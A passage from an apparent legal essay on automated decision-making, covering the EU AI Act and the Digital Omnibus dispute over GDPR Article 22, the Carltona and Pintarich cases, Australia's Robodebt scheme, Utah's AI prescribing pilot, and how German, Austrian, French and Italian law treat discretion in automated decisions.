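A ban this narrow avoids much of the trouble with Article 22. An employer dismisses far fewer people than a bank turns down for loans, so having a manager decide adds little work, and a dismissal often involves an accusation that the worker may be able to answer. The ban seems to rest on the idea that a human should make some decisions because of what they do to a person, however good the software is. It does not cover hiring, although an applicant rejected by software may lose just as much as a dismissed worker.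 For many other significant decisions, Californians depend on the privacy agency's regulations, which require businesses to give notice beforehand and in many cases to let people opt out.

The word "solely" raises the same difficulty that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced in the Uber case. If a manager signs every dismissal that the software recommends, a court will have to work out what the manager actually considered, and the employer will hold most of the evidence.

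### Regulating the system: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows its method from product safety law, which makes the manufacturer of a lift show that it is safe before anyone rides in it. Annex III of the act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. Many of them are decisions about people:

- recruitment, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers;
- admission to schools and universities, and the marking of exams;
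- eligibility for public benefits and services;
- creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance;
- certain uses by police, migration authorities and courts.

The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, and for most Annex III uses the provider makes this assessment itself. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and tell those affected that it is in use. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide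 turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties apply even if a human makes the decision, subject to the exemption for systems without material influence that Palmiotto criticises. The act therefore covers much of the decision support that Article 22 leaves out. However, it excludes some automated decisions that Article 22 covers, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. A program that only carries out rules written by people does not meet that definition, so a fixed age cut-off like the one alleged against iTutorGroup would probably not count as AI.

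The AI Act regulates whether a system works properly and whether somebody oversees it. Both matter for legitimacy but cannot settle it, because a well-tested system can still carry out an unjust rule or make decisions that nobody authorised. The legislators acknowledged this limit in recital 63, which states that classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other legislation. A bank whose scoring system fully complies with the act still needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR to refuse credit without meaningful human involvement. The act does give the applicant some rights, including a right to an explanation under Article 86.

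The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments moved them to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU gave the package final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the postponement has been in force since July. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The official reason, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, is that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were late. The delay leaves people without the act's main protections for another 16 months, though providers could fairly object that they cannot build to standards that do not exist yet. It also lets more systems escape the duties, because those already on the market when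 the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

### The dispute over Article 22

The amendments to the AI Act were one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission presented on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The other half would change the GDPR, and the member states and the European Parliament are still working on it. The Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a sentence under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if and only if one of the three exceptions applies. The proposal would also add that the contract exception applies "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

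AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

The critics' case against changing the right into a permission is weaker than it sounds. A rule that lets firms automate decisions only in three situations forbids the same things as a rule against automating outside those situations. The new sentence would also have removed the old doubt about whether the person has to object first. The critics' one good legal point is that EU courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that conditions attached to a permission deserve a more generous reading.

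The added words about the contract exception would have changed much more. Every lender has to decide whether to lend, so the decision is always necessary for the contract. If lenders no longer had to explain why software must make that decision, the exception would cover practically every automated refusal of credit, and arguably every automated rejection of a job applicant. Private firms would then have something close to the British rule, and applicants would be protected only by the safeguards they can claim afterwards. EDRi's prediction about defaults follows fairly directly from this wording.

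The data protection authorities stood to lose the test in their own guidelines, under which an automated decision is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. Their most prominent objection was to a different proposal, a new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Supervisor said it would significantly narrow the concept. The definition also matters for automated decisions because Article 22 is part of a law that applies only to personal data.

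Industry groups welcomed the clarification, and they have a serious argument. A human could in theory make almost any decision about a loan or an insurance policy. If that possibility alone meant that automation was not necessary, the contract exception could never apply, and legislators do not normally write such exceptions. Customers also benefit from a quick answer, and the Commission's text left them the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

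In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the blog Truth on the Market, Mikolaj Barczentewicz calls this the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He is more concerned about the regulators who interpret the law. He thinks they have stretched the GDPR so far that reform became necessary, and that they will do the same with any question left to their guidelines. Companies can rarely challenge guidelines in court. When Meta contested one of the Board's opinions, the EU's General Court dismissed the case because the opinion had no binding legal effects, and Meta's appeal is pending.

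His institutional point is strong, since a firm that acts on its own reading of "necessary" risks a heavy fine if it is wrong, while a regulator risks little if its guidance goes too far. But that doesn't show that the Commission chose the right words. The guidelines already accept automation where the number of cases makes human review impractical, so the exception already covers some cases. The Commission could have written that test into the article and added criteria for cost and volume, but instead it removed the comparison with a human decision. A recital says firms should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods, but only among automated ones.

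Accounts conflict on what the member states did with the proposal, mainly because the text kept changing. The Council's Presidency circulated five compromise texts between January and June 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. Barczentewicz found that in the 21 May version the Council had kept a rewritten article but restored the "right not to be subject". The clarification about human alternatives remained only in Recital 38, in the explanatory preamble.

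The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also combines a restored right with a permissive recital. It slightly rewords the contract exception. Under the present GDPR the exception applies if "the decision" is necessary for the contract, while in the June draft it applies if "such processing" is necessary, which most naturally refers to the solely automated processing. A judge could therefore take the strict view that the automation itself must be necessary. Recital 38 supports the opposite reading, since it allows a firm to automate even when a human could have decided. The CJEU uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override the articles' wording, so a bank that relied on Recital 38 alone would be taking a risk.

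Barczentewicz also objects that the Council's text has the Board specify the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. Article 70 has given the Board a similar task since the GDPR was passed, so the Council's retreat would leave regulators' role in profiling roughly unchanged, though he is right that their powers grow elsewhere in the package. The Swedish employers' federation still complained, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, that the Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

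The member states' ambassadors considered a revised text on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the final bargaining was about stronger protection for trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies. Automated decisions do not appear among the points in dispute, so the June wording is probably a good guide to the Council's position on Article 22. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the negotiating position. Germany had wanted the Commission to study the effects of the changes before proposing them, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

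Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so the Commission's wording on human alternatives could still return. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told a privacy conference in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). That will hold for Article 22 only if a bank must still be able to explain why a loan officer could not have made the decision.

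## Whether an official may hand a decision to a machine

A tax office could satisfy Article 22, notify everyone concerned and offer a human review, and still act unlawfully because the legislature had given the decision to someone else. Because a public body, unlike a private firm, needs a legal power to act, public lawyers have long asked who may use that power besides the official whom the statute names. Applied to software, their argument runs as follows:

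1. A statute gives the power to decide to a particular person, such as a minister or a commissioner.
2. That person may pass the power on only in the ways the law allows.
3. A computer program is not a person, and the ordinary rules let a power pass only to persons.
4. Therefore a program may make the decision only if a statute expressly says so.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, tells agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision under legislation. Software that does routine office work, such as allocating incoming letters, needs no such authority, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

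But the conclusion follows only if the program makes the decision, rather than serving as a tool the officer uses to make it. An officer who works out a pension on a calculator, for example, has not delegated anything to the calculator. Much of the disagreement in the cases and the scholarship is about this unstated premise.

### Ministers and their officials

The second premise is less strict than it sounds, because officials may make decisions on a minister's behalf. During the Second World War, the British Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. An assistant secretary had signed the letter, and the company argued that the minister had never considered the matter himself. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers had too many functions to perform them all in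 person, so responsible officials acted with their authority. In law the official's decision was the minister's own, so no delegation took place. A minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for it to Parliament.

Part of this reasoning applies to software. Nobody could personally calculate millions of benefit payments, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. But Lord Greene had in mind people with judgement of their own, who can notice that a case is odd and ask a superior about it. Courts don't extend the principle to every human deputy either. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the internment order personally and a junior minister had done so instead.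 A law that rules out a junior minister would presumably rule out a program too.

In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the same court, attributes the awkward fit to the way English public law developed. It had no idea of the state as a legal actor, and judges controlled government by controlling individual officials. Judges have already adapted that model to large bureaucracies, which gives him some hope that they can adapt it to automation, though he expects the conceptual hurdles to be higher.

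The British Parliament has authorised some automated decisions by statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Tax law had no equivalent for certain penalties, and in *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017) a tax tribunal ruled against a late-filing penalty because the statute required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. Parliament responded with the Finance Act 2020, which retrospectively allowed the tax authority to use computers for its officers' functions. Ministers evidently doubted that the *Carltona* principle was enough to permit this.

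### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then entered some details into a computer template. The system produced and posted a letter, which Celantano did not read, agreeing to accept "a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January 2015 and describing this as a payout figure that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on the last day. The office then told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only a very minor part of the interest.

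In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. The judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that his reading of the office's letter was the natural one, but dismissed his appeal by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The tax official, Celantano, had decided to give Pintarich time to pay. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked authority to waive so much, so the letter did not express a decision to waive it.

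Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when government departments already rely on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to waive the interest, and intended to send a letter. In Kerr's view, it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown what they had sent because it differed from their private thoughts. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success.

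The computer in *Pintarich* only worded a letter that a person had caused it to send, so the case is not strictly about an automated decision. But a program has no mental process, at least in the sense those judges had in mind, so under the majority's definition its output is not a decision unless a statute makes it one. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, took the case as a reason to ask whether the traditional doctrines still suit their purpose.

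The majority's approach supports the argument for express authority, but it disadvantages the person who relied on the letter and lets an agency benefit from its own failure to consider the matter. Had an officer read the letter and signed it, Pintarich would have had a decision to rely on. Kerr's approach handles this better and is compatible with requiring express authority. An invalid decision can still be a decision, as when a court sets aside an unlawful decision by a human official. Kerr pointed out that the tax office could have argued that its letter was an invalid decision but had chosen not to. On his approach, an applicant could challenge an unauthorised automated refusal, and the agency could not answer that there was no decision to review.

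### Statutes that treat the output as the official's decision

Legislators can avoid this difficulty by declaring that a computer's decision counts as a person's. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, inserted in 2001, lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in areas such as migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Under current drafting practice, such a provision must specify the administrative actions it covers and identify, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility.

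*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) notes that people sometimes call these "computer delegation" provisions. The name is a little misleading, because in law the Secretary does not hand the power to the computer. The statute treats her as having decided the case herself. *Carltona* used the same technique, but there an official had considered whether to take the factory. Under these provisions, a Secretary may be the legal author of 10,000 decisions that nobody considered.

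This fiction is useful because a claimant knows whose decision to appeal against. But some powers require the decision-maker to form a judgment. If a statute lets the Secretary waive a debt when she is satisfied that a family's circumstances are special, treating a program's decision as hers does not explain how the program could be satisfied of that. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel therefore tells agencies to seek legal advice before they automate a decision that involves discretion or evaluation, partly because fixed criteria may rule out choices that the law was intended to leave open.

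### The American doctrine

In the United States, the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has not used it to strike down a statute since 1935. Another line of cases concerns whether agencies may pass their power on. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court presumed that agency heads may delegate decisions to their subordinates, but not to outside bodies unless Congress has authorised it. Software is neither a subordinate nor an outside body, so one can argue by analogy to either.

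Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argued that machine learning can fit within existing doctrine, even when an algorithm's output is final. Developers have to specify a machine-learning system's objective mathematically, for instance to minimise the number of wrong predictions, weighting some kinds of error more heavily than others. Officials who adopt such a system must therefore state its goal more precisely than Congress usually does, given that courts have accepted the "public interest" as an intelligible principle. Courts have been more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties, because a private party may use it for its own advantage, but an algorithm has no business interests to pursue. Coglianese and Lehr also addressed agencies passing on their own powers, comparing algorithms to the measuring instruments on which officials already rely,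 such as an air-quality monitor, which an environmental inspector can use without being thought to have delegated her judgement.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Constitution forbids automated decisions as such. On this account, officials make the decision because they choose the objective, the data and the threshold, and can switch the system off. The unstated premise in the argument for express authority would then be false in many cases, and an agency could automate without a new statute.

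Comparing an algorithm to a measuring instrument works best for facts that exist independently of the measurement, such as the amount of soot in the air. It works less well for judgements such as whether a parent is fit to care for a child, where the statute calls for someone to weigh considerations. A model's goal can also be mathematically exact but differ from the statute's, as when the model predicts which claims past investigators marked as fraudulent and the statute defines fraud differently. The algorithm has no self-interest, but the worry about private parties remains because a vendor with commercial interests may have chosen the objective. The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests where the limit lies. The Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the agency remained in control and the company only advised it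 on the key figures.

Generative AI weakens the argument further. An agency that licenses a general-purpose language model instructs it in ordinary words and does not set its training objective. Those instructions may be as clear as a manual for human staff, but they lack the mathematical exactness that Coglianese and Lehr relied on.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits agency, Centrelink, pays people according to what they earn each fortnight. The tax office has records of what employers have paid them over a longer period, usually a year. For many years Centrelink had compared the two sets of records to find discrepancies, and its officers had then investigated individual cases, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt the agency largely stopped these investigations. Instead,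 a computer sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the annual figure. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, recalculated their benefit and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully tells Centrelink that she is earning nothing. The tax office records her income for the year as A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

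| | Fortnights 1 to 13, in work | Fortnights 14 to 26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 each | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 each | A$500 each |
| Benefit correctly paid | None | Full rate |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$200 each |

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$2,600, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and those who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year are the least likely to have done so. If she had instead secretly claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights she worked, averaging would have halved her earnings in those fortnights and understated her debt.

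Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that the legislation did not support debts calculated in this way. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was necessary, and the Royal Commission later found that Cabinet had been misled. In 2017 members of the administrative tribunal began setting aside individual debts on legal grounds. The department did not take those rulings to a court, so nothing forced it to change the system. In 2018 an outside law firm also doubted that averaging was lawful, and the department left the firm's advice in draft. The government gave way only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was invalid.

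The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from families who linked their relatives' suicides to the debts. A news story, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), reports that at least 450,000 people were wrongly assessed as debtors. According to Sales, the government refunded A$740 million to over 381,000 people. Fewer people received refunds than were wrongly assessed, mainly because not everyone had paid.

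Robodebt's computer acted without authority, as critics often say, even though section 6A had allowed programs to make social security decisions since 2001. That section covered only decisions that the Secretary could lawfully make, and she could not claim money back without adequate evidence that someone had been overpaid in particular fortnights. An officer who averaged income by hand would have acted just as unlawfully. An automated decision by a public body therefore needs legal authority both for using the computer and for the rule the computer applies. By removing the officers who used to check payslips, the government was able to repeat one legal mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

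A program can also lose its authority when Parliament amends a statute and nobody updates the code. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, described this problem in a report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The report examined the automated system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations, and Brennan and colleagues cite its finding that the employment department had cancelled people's income support unlawfully.

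### What Australia has done since

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government announced in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. The government has not yet legislated one.

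A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. *Automated Decision Making* (Gregor, Wong and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially contributes to. This will help people find out about automation, but it does not affect whether an agency had the power to automate.

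Meanwhile, Parliament has authorised more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill passed on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The government described the automation provisions as covering tasks such as processing claims and payments, but Brennan and colleagues found that one clause of the bill as introduced let the scheme's chief executive automate actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. Another clause let the minister add to the list of automated provisions without a new act.

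The clause on states of mind is the legislative answer to *Pintarich*. If a decision needs a mental process, Parliament can declare that the computer's operation is enough. Brennan and colleagues would generally allow officials to automate discretion only for decisions that clearly benefit the person. Their proposal makes sense in terms of authority, because few people need protection from a decision made too readily in their favour.

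The government made some concessions as the bill went through Parliament. An amendment in the House of Representatives requires the chief executive to publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026). The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's changes. Before recovering a debt, the agency must now tell the participant that it exists and why, give her 28 days to respond, and then explain its decision. The list contains no change to the automation provisions themselves.

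In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill for a mandatory framework for automated decisions across the federal government. It would not create any new power to automate. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) gives as a reason the government's tool for assessing aged-care funding. For a time, human assessors had no power to override its results, so the software's result was final even though a person was involved. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own rules.

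### Licensed professions

The law also reserves some decisions outside government for certain people. In the United States, only a practitioner licensed by law can order a prescription drug for a patient, and the states decide whom to license. A company that wants software to prescribe therefore needs permission, much as an agency does.

Utah has approved a pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. Nolla's system may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to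 the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

For the first 100 patients, the software advises a doctor, who prescribes. From the 101st, patients may be using the cream before any doctor has seen the case, so the prescription depends on the state's permission to the company instead of a physician's licence. The stages resemble the way hospitals train young doctors, with less supervision as they prove themselves. But they provide limited evidence of safety. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 cases without one, about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, where most errors mean irritated skin or a treatment that does not work, but they would be alarming for heart drugs.

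A licence certifies a doctor's skill, but it also holds the doctor accountable, because a medical board can revoke it if the doctor proves careless. Utah can end the pilot, but no prescriber's career is at stake in the 600th prescription. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a licensed practitioner under federal drug law if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration has cleared it. Unlike Australia's section 6A, the bill does not attribute the prescribing decision to a person.

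## Discretion and the treatment of individual cases

An agency with clear statutory authority to automate must still consider what happens to the judgement its officials used to exercise. This depends first on whether the decision is bound or discretionary. In a bound decision, the result follows from the facts. If the law sets a fixed fine for driving 20 km/h over the limit, the authority must impose it on a driver who did so. In a discretionary decision, the official may choose between outcomes in light of the individual case, as when a statute provides that an official "may" waive a debt.

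A bound decision can still be difficult. Suppose the law requires an office to accept a late claim if the claimant was not at fault. The official has no choice once he finds that she was not at fault, but he must first judge whether she was, and no list of facts will settle that for every claimant.

### Policies and exceptions

Offices that handle many similar cases adopt policies because otherwise the outcome would depend on which official handled the case. English law allows this, but officials must be willing to consider exceptions. Lawyers call a refusal to do so fettering of discretion.

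In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords considered a ministry that could give firms grants for new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority might have a policy so precise that one could call it a rule, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry had listened to British Oxygen, so the company lost. The rule against fettering discretion therefore entitles a person to argue for an exception, which the authority can still refuse.

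The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The agency that pays disability benefits had largely replaced the testimony of job experts with a printed grid that classified claimants as "disabled" or "not disabled" based on their age, education, work experience and physical capacity. The Court upheld the grid, partly because claimants could still offer evidence that it did not fit their case.

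A program that refuses every application below a threshold, with no route to anyone who could make an exception, breaks the English rule against fettering discretion, just as a clerk does if his manager has told him never to make exceptions. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of national laws, Ferrari Zumbini reports that British authorities may automate discretionary decisions unless a specific rule forbids it. In *Khan Properties*, the requirement that an officer make the decision was such a rule. Ferrari Zumbini adds that a court could still find that an excessively rigid algorithmic policy fetters discretion.

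### What a score does to discretion

An official who receives a score remains legally free to depart from it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, note that German law poses few obstacles to decision support. But an official who always follows the score has in effect adopted a policy that nobody wrote down or approved.

Such a policy is harder to argue with than the £25 rule. British Oxygen knew the criterion and could explain why it was a poor one for a firm that bought cheap items in huge numbers. Someone with a housing priority score of 41 does not know which circumstances to bring up, and the housing officer may not either. Suppose the officer sees that she has severe asthma and lives in a damp flat. If the score already reflects her health, moving her up the list would count it twice, but if it does not, leaving her where she is would ignore it. The officer can use his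 discretion properly only if he knows which circumstances the score already reflects.

### Germany and Austria

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". That margin is the latitude courts leave an authority in judging whether someone meets a legal condition, for example when an examiner marks an essay.

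According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, one purpose of the section was to ensure that only the legislature could decide which procedures to automate. Practical examples are still few, and they cite vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. The rule on the fee, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the condition that no discretion exists.

Whether an official has discretion is an imperfect guide to whether a machine can make the decision. Some bound decisions depend on phrases such as "prevailing public interest". Courts review these decisions in full, so the authority has no margin of appreciation, but the phrase would be very hard to turn into a formula. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a wider reading of section 35a that would exclude such decisions from automation too, but find no basis for it in the legislative history. Conversely,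 automation may be lawful when an official has discretion on paper but only one lawful option in practice.

An automated decision that breaches section 35a is unlawful, and if it called for discretion it may have no legal effect. But more specific statutes can depart from the section, and the tax and social codes permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This seems the better test, because unusual cases can arise under any power, including one that leaves no discretion. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 also omits the discretion condition, and requires regular checks of the algorithm and a non-digital route to advice and hearings.

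In its modernisation agenda, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed in 2025, the German federal government promises rules suited to automation and, to cut red tape, wider discretion. These aims conflict because section 35a rules out full automation of discretionary decisions. The industry association Bitkom lists a legal basis for fully automated decisions among the agenda's projects. According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a further bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act should reach the cabinet by the end of 2026.

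Austria is moving the other way. Its Constitutional Court held in 1987 that a computer-generated decision need not result from a particular person's thinking, which is almost the reverse of the majority's view in *Pintarich*. The explanatory notes to a 2026 draft law, the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, state that discretion alone does not rule out full automation. An authority could decide in advance how it will use its discretion and program the software accordingly, at least for decisions with a simple structure. Under the draft, a person could choose a human decision at the start or object afterwards. An objection would cancel the automated decision and bring in an official. The draft has since become a government bill, Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026).

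### France and Italy

The Austrian notes would normally exclude systems that keep changing how they produce their results. The French Constitutional Council had made this distinction in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. Parliament had expanded when an authority could base an individual decision solely on an algorithm, and a group of senators objected that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations. The Council upheld the provision, reasoning that the authority was not abandoning its power because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance.

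The Council attached conditions, including an administrative appeal that the authority may not decide using the algorithm alone. The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, clearly and in detail, how it was used in their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

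This leaves room for machine learning. An agency could train, test, freeze and approve a model, but it could not use a system that kept learning from new cases and changed its rule from one day to the next. It is less certain that the thousands of weights in a frozen model amount to criteria defined in advance, because the official who approved the model could not have stated the rule it applies.

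The Italian cases began with a 2015 school reform, under which the state hired tens of thousands of teachers and software matched them to posts. Some teachers ended up far from home or in a type of school they had not chosen, while colleagues ranked below them got what they had asked for. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, decided in the teachers' favour because they could not find out how the software had reached these results. It treated the program as an administrative rule, written by people and open to full review by judges. The court reasoned that software has no discretion, so the authority must use its own when it designs the program, and the program must contain a reasonable answer for every possible case, even unlikely ones.

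In the April ruling, the judges mainly had in mind standardised procedures without discretionary appraisal, though Ferrari Zumbini credits the ruling with accepting algorithms even in discretionary procedures. Ruling 8472 of December 2019 states more clearly that there is no reason to limit algorithms to bound decisions, provided that people can learn how the algorithm works and an official can overrule it. Parliament has since been more cautious. Under Law 132 of 2025, a public body may use AI only to support an official, who remains solely responsible for the decision.

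### Discretion at the design stage

Ferrari Zumbini's main argument extends the reasoning of the April ruling. She writes that when an agency automates a discretionary decision, officials exercise their discretion when they configure the system, rather than when they decide each case. One of her examples is a hospital waiting list, for which the authority must fix the importance of each factor once and for all.

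Suppose the program gives each patient one point for every month of waiting and five points for each grade of severity. A patient with grade 3 who has waited ten months scores 25 and goes ahead of a patient with grade 4 who has waited four months and scores 24. If each grade counted for seven points, they would score 31 and 32, and the second patient would go first. Whoever set the weight at five therefore decided the order of these two patients without seeing either file.

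Her other example is a municipality that asks a company to optimise its bus routes. Somebody has to decide whether to prioritise shorter journeys, lower costs or wider coverage. If the municipality does not, the company's technician will, perhaps without noticing, and an unelected person will have made a choice that belonged to elected politicians. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the municipality should ask for several plans with different weightings and choose one itself.

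When officials exercise discretion by setting a scoring system's weights in advance, and the authority publishes those weights, citizens can publicly dispute whether a factor should count for five points or seven. They cannot do this with the habits of 200 caseworkers. The advantage shrinks with statistical models, because their weights come from past cases and may repeat what earlier officials did. An agency that exercises discretion only at the design stage also faces a legal difficulty, because it fetters its discretion by leaving officials unable to consider anything new that a person raises.

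Ferrari Zumbini concludes that the division between bound and discretionary decisions is no longer enough. She adds a second one, between human, automated and hybrid decisions, which gives six combinations:

| | Bound | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Human | An official checks by hand whether an applicant meets a fixed residence requirement | An official decides whether to requisition Carltona's factory |
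| Automated | A speed camera system issues a fine | A program ranks patients by preset weights |
| Hybrid | Software picks out a tax return and an official checks it | An official awards a benefit after seeing an AI-generated score |

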